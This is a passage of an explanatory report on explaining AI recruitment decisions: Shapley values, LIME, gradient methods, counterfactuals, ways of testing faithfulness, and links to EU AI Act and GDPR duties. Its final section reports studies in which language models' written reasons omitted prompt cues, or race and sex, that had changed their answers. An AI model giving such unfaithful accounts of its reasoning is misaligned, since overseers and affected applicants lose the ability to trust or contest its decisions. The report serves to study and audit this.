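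φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, and the sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when the model receives only those features. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in the score when *i* is added to the set. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from adding feature *i* when features are added in random order.

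Take a model with two features, years of experience and a professional certificate, and scores from 0 to 1 (illustrative):

| Known features | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Experience only | 0.50 |
| Certificate only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Adding experience first raises the score by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding it after the certificate raises the score by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60, so its average effect is +0.30. Adding the certificate first lowers the score by 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.20. Adding it after experience raises the score by 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.60, so its average effect is 0.

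The two values correctly add up to 0.30, the difference between the full score and the starting score. But a recruiter who sees a zero beside the certificate will probably conclude that the model ignored it, although it changed the score in both contexts. *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the guide to the neural network library Captum, supports that reading by saying that a zero score "means no contribution from that particular feature". When the model already has an applicant's experience, the certificate raises the score by 0.10. If that applicant asked whether the certificate had counted, an employer relying on the attribution would wrongly say no.

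Interaction values show effects that the average hides. For tree models, SHAP can return them as a matrix, with each feature's main effect on the diagonal and each pair's joint effect split between two cells. In the example, the joint effect is 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.20, so each cell contains 0.10. The certificate's row shows a main effect of −0.10 and an interaction with experience of +0.10, which cancel out. The matrix can be long, since a model with 40 features has 780 pairs, and some effects involve three or more features. The library shapiq computes exact interactions of any order for tree models, but few recruiters would read them.

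Lundberg and Lee justified the use of Shapley values with a proof of uniqueness. They considered every method that explains an output as a starting value plus one number per feature, and required three properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers and the starting value add up to the output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every context, its number does not fall.

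Only Shapley values have all three. However, the proof takes v(S) as given and does not define what it means for a feature to be unavailable to the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that how this is defined is often the most consequential choice in the method.

### Computing the values

An exact calculation needs a score for every possible set of features, and d features form 2^d sets. Twenty features form about a million sets and 40 form more than a trillion, so most software uses a shortcut.

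Kernel SHAP works with any model. It samples sets of features, obtains a score for each set and fits a weighted linear regression to the scores, with each feature coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A set of size *s* gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where d is the total number of features and C(d, s) is the number of sets of size *s*. Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they best isolate the effects of single features. If the regression includes every set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

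By default, SHAP uses 2d + 2,048 samples for a model with d features, or 2,128 samples for 40 features. With 100 background applications, one explanation takes 212,800 model evaluations, and explaining a month's 10,000 applications takes about 2.1 billion. As an illustration, a model that can score 100,000 applications a second would need about six hours.

Tree SHAP is much faster for models made of decision trees, because it follows the branches instead of trying out sets of features one by one. Its results are exact, and its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is roughly 400,000 steps per application. Linear models are simpler still. If the features are independent, each feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value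 and the average. The documentation of Alibi, another explanation library, recommends such specialised algorithms wherever possible, as faster and more accurate than Kernel SHAP.

### Choices that change the answer

Most models cannot process an application with a missing field, so the software simulates one by filling in values from the background dataset and averaging the resulting scores. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of background dataset.

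Suppose a linear model adds 2 points for each year of experience, and an applicant has 8 years. If the background is all applicants, who average 5 years, experience contributes +6 to the applicant's score. If it is the shortlisted applicants, who average 10, experience contributes −4. Both numbers are correct, since the first helps to explain why this person scored above the average applicant and the second why they scored below the average shortlisted applicant. An employer explaining a rejection probably needs the shortlist as the background, but a developer may have set the software to use all the training data.

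A larger background dataset gives a steadier average but takes longer to compute. SHAP's documentation for tree models suggests using 100 to 1,000 random records, with running time proportional to the number of records. For Kernel SHAP on large problems, it suggests using a single reference record or a summary made by clustering. This is faster, but the reference may be an average applicant who doesn't resemble any real one.

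#### Related features

Correlated features, such as age and experience, cause a harder problem. The interventional approach fills in missing fields without regard to the known ones, so it may give a 24-year-old 30 years of experience. The training data contains no such applicant, so the model's score may be meaningless. The conditional approach avoids this by filling in only values that are plausible given the known fields, but estimating which values are plausible is difficult with many features.

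The conditional approach can also give credit to a feature the model does not use. In the extreme case, age and experience are perfectly correlated and the model uses only experience. Knowing either one is then enough to determine the score, so the conditional approach splits the credit equally between them, while the interventional approach gives age none.

Researchers disagree about which approach to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional approach for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the conditional approach for risk management. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey themselves advise reporting interventional values by default and discussing conditional values where the relation between features is meaningful. In a discrimination check of the ranking system, interventional values help to show whether the model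 uses age in its calculation, while conditional values help to show whether its scores are associated with age.

A user of SHAP's tree explainer can switch between approaches without noticing. By default, the explainer uses the interventional approach if given background data. Otherwise, it uses counts of the training cases that went down each branch, which partly reflect how the features are related.

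#### Sampling, defaults and units

Kernel SHAP samples sets of features at random, so two runs on the same application can give different numbers. More samples reduce the variation, but slowly. When software instead samples random orders of features, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Some zero scores come from a default setting. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, Kernel SHAP has kept only the top ten features by default. In a model with 40 features, at least 30 get a zero, even if they have a small effect on the output. A provider that wants to know whether the model uses age should turn this selection off.

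For many tree models, SHAP attributions are in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. An attribution of +0.5 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but a probability of 0.90 only to 0.94. A recruiter who reads these attributions as percentage points will misjudge how much each feature changed the predicted probability.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the background data, how missing features are handled, the number of samples and the random seed. A provider that keeps attributions as evidence should also store these settings, because nobody can reproduce the attributions without them.

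### Local surrogate models

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single input:

1. It creates many variations of the application by changing or removing fields.
2. It obtains the model's score for each variation.
3. It gives more weight to the variations that are closest to the original.
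4. It fits a simple model to the weighted scores, usually a linear one with few features. The coefficients are the explanation.

Kernel SHAP follows the same steps as LIME but with one particular set of weights. LIME sets its weights by a rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee pointed out that its results can therefore violate local accuracy or consistency. LIME's users also have to decide how quickly the weight should fall with distance, and no theory gives the right value.

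In the two-feature example, if the complete application has a weight of 1 and each missing feature halves the weight, the best-fitting linear model has a coefficient of 0.33 for experience and 0.03 for the certificate. It predicts 0.58 for the complete application, not 0.60. Feature ablation is simpler. It removes one feature at a time from the complete application and records the fall in the score.

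| Method | Experience | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0 |
| Local linear model with the weights above | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.10 |

All of these results are calculated correctly. Feature ablation measures what this applicant would lose if the model had no information about the certificate. Shapley values also count the case in which the model has no information about the experience. The ablation figures add up to 0.50, more than the 0.30 to be explained, because each one includes the joint effect.

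Because LIME creates its variations at random, repeated runs can give different explanations. Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4. They gave LIME 2 and SHAP 5 for avoiding false positives and false negatives, though the 5 applies to exact Shapley values and not to approximations such as Kernel SHAP. The scores are expert judgements, not measurements. They asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then revised all of them based on the literature.

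### Gradient methods

For neural networks, an approach based on gradients takes less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The software that trains the network already computes gradients, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every input.

A plain gradient fails where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so the plain gradient makes the feature look almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients solves this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

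IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the result is the full 0.993. Software typically approximates the integral in 20 to 300 steps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of features, so the method suits inputs with many features, such as images and text. DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on the baseline and needs only one backward pass.

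Captum also returns a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the output. A small delta means the numerical approximation is good, but it doesn't show that the baseline is sensible. Captum's guide says that a baseline of zeros can work for many tasks, while Sarpong and Commey consider it almost always wrong for images, where zero means black. In hiring data, zeros might describe an applicant aged 0 with no education, unless the developer has rescaled the data so that zero is the average.

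Gradient methods require access to the network's internals. They do not work for decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

### Rules and counterfactuals

Anchors explains a decision with a short rule instead of attributions. It searches for a rule under which the model's decision rarely changes when the other fields vary. For the ranking system, it might return "at least six years of experience and a forklift licence". If the rule has a precision of 95%, then 95% of the variations that satisfy it get the same decision. A recruiter can read such a rule quickly, but it may apply to very few applicants, and its precision depends on how the software generates the variations. The search is also random, and Sovrano and colleagues gave Anchors 1 out of 5 for stability.

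RuleFit describes the whole model. It grows many decision trees, turns their branches into rules and combines the rules in a linear model that drops most of them. To explain an existing model, RuleFit is trained to predict that model's scores, so its rules are accurate only to the extent that those predictions are. RuleFit can also replace the original model.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision, such as "with two more years of experience, you would have made the shortlist". DiCE, a widely used tool, searches for several different changes that are each as small as possible. The user has to define what counts as small, for example whether a year of experience is a bigger change than a certificate. The user also has to specify which features can change, or the software may suggest that an applicant become younger. It may also suggest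 a change that cannot happen alone, such as ten more years of experience at the same age.

Ranking complicates counterfactual explanations because whether an applicant makes the shortlist depends on the other applicants as well as on the applicant's own score. A counterfactual that meets this month's cut-off may not meet next month's, so the employer should not present it as a promise.

### Models that are interpretable by design

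All of these methods try to recover reasons from a model that does not display them. A provider can avoid the problem by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or an additive model. The Explainable Boosting Machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is an additive model:

score = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

It learns a separate curve for each feature and, if the developer allows it, a table for each of a few pairs of features. It calculates its output directly from the contributions, so explaining the output requires no sampling or approximation. In the two-feature example, a table for the pair would show that the certificate counts against applicants in one context and for them in another. A reviewer can examine the whole curve for age before release, and the developer can edit it.

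The documentation for the method's R package, *interpret* (Jenkins, Nori and colleagues, 2026), says the model is as accurate as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. This is the developers' own assessment, so a provider should compare the models on its own data. An additive model also needs meaningful columns, such as years of experience, and cannot process the free text of a CV.

### Libraries and their maintenance

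| Library | Main methods | Latest release | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | Shapley values | 0.52.0, May 2026 | Maintained |
| Captum | Gradient methods, ablation, LIME and SHAP for PyTorch models | 0.9.0, April 2026 | Maintained; the Captum Insights interface has ended |
| InterpretML | Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.7.7, March 2026 | Maintained |
| shaprpy | Shapley values for related features | 0.4.3, January 2026 | Maintained |
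| LIME (Python) | Local surrogate models | 0.2.0.1, June 2020 | No release for over six years |

These dates come from SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), piwheels' *captum*, NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026), Norsk Regnesentral's *py changelog* (2026) and, for LIME, DepScope's *lime*. DepScope also counts about 112,700 weekly downloads of the Python LIME package, which means many organisations still use it. The tracker Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the package's code to July 2024 and lists 124 open issues. Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty's *lime*, a separate version for R, has a named maintainer. Other well-known libraries include Alibi, IBM's AIX360 and DiCE.

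Updating an explanation tool can change its results. According to the changelog on R-universe, a July 2025 update to the R package kernelshap corrected an error in its weights. The differences were typically very small, but a provider that compares explanations from before and after such an update needs to know which version produced each one.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* that most explanation libraries, including Captum and AIX360, focus on producing explanations and offer few ways to test them. The Quantus library provides metrics for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed.

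### Systems built on large language models

Feature attribution works best with a fixed set of input columns and a single numerical output. A recruitment system built on a large language model may have neither, because it processes a CV as a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and produces its assessment as text.

As an illustration, Kernel SHAP's default setting would require 4,048 calls to the model to explain the output for one CV of 1,000 tokens, or about 40 million calls for a month's 10,000 applications. Treating the CV as eight sections reduces this to 256 calls per CV for exact Shapley values, but the explanation can then show only that the work history section was important, not which phrase in it mattered.

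It is also unclear what a missing token means. Deleting "not" from "did not complete the course" reverses the meaning, and deleting half the words produces text unlike any CV. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions to single tokens ignore how words combine, and describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. Attention weights, which govern how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, are an unreliable explanation because different weights can produce nearly the same output.

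The system may also give different outputs for the same input. Suppose, for illustration, that a CV's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Comparing one run with a phrase to one run without it cannot show that the phrase adds 2 points. Measuring the effect to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 18 runs with the phrase and 18 without it. Many providers also have no access to the model's internals. The recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues studied, for instance, uses another company's model. Customers who can use such a model only as an online service usually cannot compute its gradients.

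Vendors and researchers therefore offer other kinds of explanation.

**Cited sources.** The system attaches a passage from the CV or job description to each statement in its assessment. Ordinary software can check that a quoted passage appears in the document, which catches invented qualifications. Checking whether the passage supports the statement is harder and usually requires a person or another model. Even a perfect citation shows only that the statement is true, not which factors affected the score. For example, the system could correctly cite an applicant's six years in warehouse management even though the applicant's address lowered the score.

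**Model-written reasons.** The system prompts the model to explain its score in words. This takes little effort, and the result is easy to read. If the model writes its reasons after the score, they cannot have influenced it. Reasons written first can influence the score, because the model produces each token in light of the earlier ones, but they may still leave out something that mattered. A provider can test a stated reason by changing the relevant fact in the CV and running the system again. If the model named a licence as decisive but the score stays the same without it, the stated reason was probably wrong.

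**Tools that read internal activations.** Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations, for example to predict an applicant's sex from a CV that does not mention it. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher changes the activations along the direction that the probe found and checks whether the applicant's score changes. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time, without the researcher having to choose what to look for. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it, but these labels are interpretations and can be wrong. Both tools need access to the model's activations, so only its developer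 can use them unless the model's parameters are published. The results are more useful to engineers than to recruiters or applicants.

A provider can also reduce what it has to explain by using the language model only to extract facts from the CV, such as years of experience and licences held, and calculating the score from those facts with an additive model. Recruiters can check the extracted facts against the CV and inspect the calculation. However, the score leaves out anything the language model might have inferred from the rest of the text.

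## How explanations are tested, and whether they meet the legal duties

An explanation can be easy to read and still describe the model inaccurately. Researchers test for this mostly by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The legal standard instead concerns what a recruiter or a rejected applicant can do with the explanation, so an explanation that meets one standard may fail the other.

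### The main tests

| Test | Procedure | Good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | Remove features one by one, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest | The score falls quickly |
| Insertion | Start from an empty input and add features in the same order | The score rises quickly |
| Infidelity | Change the input many times and compare the change in score that the attributions predict with the actual change | A small average squared gap |
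| Sufficiency | Keep only the features that the explanation names | The score falls little |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features and keep the rest | The score falls a lot |
| Stability | Change the input slightly, or run the method again | The explanation hardly changes |
| Planted ground truth | Build a model whose reasons are known in advance | The explanation matches them |

Unlike the other tests, stability tests do not measure faithfulness. A method that returned the same attribution for every applicant would be useless, but it would score perfectly on stability.

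The other tests can contradict one another. Suppose a model gives an applicant the full score of 1, and two explanations each name one feature as the reason (illustrative numbers):

| Named feature | Score with this feature alone | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a: years of experience | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
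| b: forklift licence | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |

Experience is the better explanation by sufficiency, but the licence is better by comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct. They may disagree because the applicant's job titles contain much of the same information as the years of experience, so removing the years has little effect on the model's output.

A third measure, infidelity, compares the score changes an attribution predicts with the actual changes. If an attribution assigns 0.4 to experience and 0.2 to the licence, it predicts that removing them one at a time will lower the score by 0.4 and 0.2. The actual falls are 0.1 and 0.3, so the infidelity is the mean of the squared errors, 0.09 and 0.01, which is 0.05. An attribution of 0.1 and 0.3 would have an infidelity of zero.

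### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20, where removing the features singly lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features as the named ones:

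| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins one test. The first predicts every single removal perfectly and comes last on the other two.

Shanklin and colleagues then broke eight published tests down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that better measurement will not remove the disagreement, because it is not measurement error. A list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that the score depends on these features, or that these features are enough to support the score. Whoever uses the explanation must first decide which meaning applies, and its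 purpose can help them decide.

Some tests also favour methods that work the same way as the test. Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular data sets, with three types of model. One of their tests measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the attributions match the changes in the output when features are altered. They grouped the models by accuracy and averaged the scores within each group. For cases that every model classified correctly, the averages were 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. Feature ablation calculates its attributions in almost the same way as the test does, so its high scores are weak evidence that its explanations are better. On a form of the deletion test, the three methods scored nearly the same.

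LIME was the steadiest of the three under small changes to the input. Its explanations changed by 0.12 to 0.45 on average, and Kernel SHAP's by 0.99 to 1.40. This reverses the expert stability scores from Sovrano and colleagues. Pereira and colleagues allowed Kernel SHAP only 200 samples, on data sets with up to 1,776 features, which may explain some of its instability. The experts also marked LIME down for varying between runs. But LIME was the least faithful method in the first test, so a provider that reported stability alone could choose the wrong tool.

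#### The effect of the baseline

Deletion and insertion tests replace removed features with a substitute, called the baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier using 11 baselines, including black, average values, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking, measured on more than 2,000 photographs, changed so much with the baseline that a developer could choose one that made a favoured method win.

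The insertion ranking, measured on 14,000 explanations, was much steadier, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline, and 80% of the score came from steps at which the image was still unlike the classifier's normal inputs, so methods scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. No commonly used baseline removed the information while keeping the image realistic.

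Picard and colleagues also proved that the problem affects even linear models. Suppose a model gives 3 points per licence and 1 point per year of experience, and an applicant has one licence and ten years of experience. If the baseline is zero, removing the years lowers the score by 10 points and removing the licence lowers it by 3, so the best explanation ranks the years first. If the test adds the same amount of noise to each field, the licence field changes the score three times as much as the years field, so the best explanation ranks the licence first. A provider that reports a deletion score for its ranking system should therefore state the baseline and explain why it suits job applications.

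### Benchmarks with known answers

Another approach is to build models whose workings are known. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, adapted the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small behaviour. They constructed small neural networks by hand, each with one type of logic, and compared the attributions with the correct ones on 1,000 test records. The average squared errors over five trials, for three of the networks, were:

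| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |

Every method in the table handled the weighted sum. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them in the second test probably comes from poor approximation. The errors in the last column need more caution because Lee and colleagues worked out the correct attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. A method that divides joint effects differently therefore scores worse even when its calculation is right.

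The benchmark also exposed a software fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT, which had an error of 62.9 on a network in which some features had no influence on the predicted class. Captum's developers had applied a normalisation step at the wrong point, and the error fell to zero once Lee and colleagues corrected this. A provider can run tests like these whenever it updates its explanation library.

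To test attribution methods on text, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A good attribution should put all its weight on that word. Feature ablation put 100% there, Shapley value sampling 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. No method exceeded 8% on a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably. A real CV has no single trigger word, so attributions for a recruitment system built on a language model are unlikely to do better.

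*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) trained models on artificial images, time series and tables, then tested nine explanation methods on them, though not every method on every type of data. It defined a component's true importance as the change in the model's output when that component was altered, and scored each method by its overlap with the true importance, with 1 as a perfect match. The best scores were only 0.38 on images and 0.52 on time series. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients, 0.60 for Kernel SHAP and 0.56 for LIME.

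The result for tables depends heavily on how the test defines a correct explanation. The table had three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The researchers lowered a feature by one step and treated the resulting change in output as the correct answer, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP compared each record with a baseline of zero, so they measured something different. Because even known answers depend on what an explanation is meant to describe, a provider should pick the benchmark whose definition matches the question its users ask.

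### What the Act asks of an explanation

Explanations serve the deployer before use (Article 13), the overseer during use (Article 14), and the affected person after a decision (Article 86). Article 86 requires the explanation to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles mentions faithfulness, but an overseer can hardly interpret a score "correctly", as Article 14 puts it, if the explanation misdescribes how the model reached that score. According to Recital 171, an explanation under Article 86 should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so it has to contain something they could dispute.

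Feature attribution covers only part of what Article 86 requires. Suppose recruiters read only the 400 highest-ranked applications, which puts that month's cut-off at 78, and an applicant scores 71. An attribution can show why the applicant scored 71. But the main elements of the decision not to interview the applicant also include the cut-off and the fact that no recruiter opened the application. The employer has to supply these facts itself.

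#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 86, but it has ruled on a similar right in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, under which a person subject to automated decision-making can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment was unfavourable.

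The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not set a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

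For the ranking system, a list of 40 attributions would probably fail because it is unclear. A fluent summary that does not reflect the model's calculation would also fail, because it does not describe what the company "actually applied". The software company could not refuse all disclosure by calling its model a secret.

The GDPR right may matter more to applicants than Article 86, partly because it already applies. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court held in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a ranking that determines which applications recruiters open.

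### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect explanation methods with legal articles. They selected ten methods that appear in at least ten of their 30 surveys and rated each from 1 (property absent) to 5 (fully present) on seven properties. Three properties concern faithfulness (no false positives, no false negatives and completeness), two concern robustness (stability and resistance to manipulation), and the other two are brevity and level of detail.

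A legal expert among the researchers then determined which properties each article requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Before calculating scores, the researchers excluded methods that give the wrong kind of explanation, such as those that describe only general behaviour when the article requires an explanation of one decision. For the remaining methods, they divided each rating by 5, took the weighted average within each of three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and then averaged the groups that the article requires.

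SHAP came first for every provision:

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

RuleSHAP is a version of RuleFit that uses SHAP to guide its choice of rules. Anchors' second place for Article 86 is surprising, because the study lists stability as mandatory for that article and gives Anchors the lowest possible rating for it. Anchors' overall score of 0.68 is the average of 0.70 for faithfulness, 0.33 for robustness and 1.00 for brevity. Its very short rules therefore offset explanations that can change from one run to the next, although brevity would not help an applicant who asked twice and received two different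 reasons.

The ranking also treats the ratings as quantities, although they only establish an order. A 3 is better than a 2 and worse than a 4, but it need not be worth 0.6. If it were worth 0.7, which keeps the same order, RuleSHAP would score 0.73 for Article 86 and Anchors 0.71, and they would swap places. RuleSHAP's third place is also questionable, because the published ratings give DiCE and CEM exactly the same total.

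When Sovrano and colleagues shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2 to check the results, the order of the methods within each property did not change. They did not vary the ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights. They describe the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance, and the study is most useful as such a guide. Its list of required properties can help a provider's lawyers and engineers discuss what they need, even if they ignore the totals.

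SHAP's top rating for faithfulness also does not guarantee that it identifies the "main elements" of a decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure, developed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, that uses Shapley values to choose the principal reasons US lenders must by law give when they refuse credit. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's predicted risk by 4 units, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Correcting either factor in the pair would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The applicant would also have no reason to check the record of credit use, even if it were wrong.

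Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work either. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so this method would identify neither. Shanklin and colleagues found better support for their choice of comparison case. They favour comparing the applicant with someone just above the approval line, not with an average or excellent customer, because the notice explains why the lender refused. The same reasoning suggests comparing a rejected job applicant with those who narrowly made the shortlist.

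### Monitoring explanations after release

Explanations can get worse after release as the cases change, even if the model remains accurate. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes seven instruments to track this. The main one is the share of sampled decisions whose best available explanation falls below a quality threshold, which Pathak calls the Explainability Debt Score. The quality of an explanation is:

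Q = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × steadiness

Coverage measures how much of the prediction the top eight features account for, agreement measures how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the features, and steadiness measures how little the explanations of similar cases change from week to week. The other instruments forecast when the score will cross a limit, check the most sensitive types of decision daily, trace increases to features whose values have drifted, collect experts' opinions, send cases to human review and suggest remedies.

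None of the three components tests whether an explanation is faithful. SHAP and LIME can agree and both be wrong. If they disagree because LIME is wrong, an accurate SHAP explanation can fall below the Q threshold of 0.75. For example, coverage of 0.90, agreement of 0.30 and steadiness of 0.95 give a Q of 0.73. A model that really does use 20 features would also score lower on coverage.

Pathak reports a year-long case study of a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day, with a weekly sample of 500. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while accuracy stayed at 98.46%, and Pathak says the failure at the final audit was predictable six months ahead. The figures do not support this:

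- The limit was 0.25, so a score of 0.23 on the day of the audit was not a breach. With 500 cases, the margin of error is about 0.04 either way, too wide to separate the two values.
- The forecast assumes a rise of 0.008 a week, which would add about 0.41 over the year. The recorded rise was 0.12, or about 0.0024 a week.
- At week 26 the score was 0.17. A rise of 0.008 a week from there would reach 0.25 in week 36, not in week 50 as the forecast had it.

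The mapping to the AI Act is unreliable too. Pathak writes that enforcement of Article 13 began on 2 August 2026 and that high-risk systems must now explain individual decisions on demand to regulators and affected people. The article does not yet apply to high-risk systems, and it concerns information for deployers. The right of affected people is in Article 86, which the mapping leaves out. Several other references lead to the wrong provision:

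| Provision in the mapping | Subject according to TRACE | Actual subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14(5) | Overriding unusual outputs | A check by two people in remote biometric identification; overriding is in Article 14(4) |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Monitoring after sale | Data management; monitoring after sale is in point (h) |
| Article 26(5) | Logging | The deployer's monitoring and reporting; logs are in Article 26(6) |
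| Recital 47 | Contesting individual decisions | Product safety; the right to an explanation is in recital 171 |

A provider that tests its explanations only once, before release, will not notice if they later deteriorate. It could repeat a deletion or comprehensiveness test on a monthly sample of applications and report results separately for rejected applicants and for small groups.

### Reasons written by language models

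A recruitment system built on a language model can generate written reasons for its decisions, and these read most like the explanation that Article 86 requires. Researchers test such reasons by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the stated reasons include it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used cues such as arranging the example questions so that the right answer was always option A. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the explanations almost never mentioned them.

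Newer models that reason at length before answering did better, but still poorly. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when a hint in the prompt had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions made by language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When they added realistic details such as a description of the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or sex, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign that race or sex had influenced the decisions.

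Developers have since released newer models, so these percentages may not hold for current products, but the method still works. A provider can run the same CVs under different names and compare the average scores with the reasons the system gives. If the scores differ and no reason mentions the name, the written reasons leave out a legally relevant factor, and reading them one at a time would not reveal the omission.

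### Whether imperfect explanations are good enough

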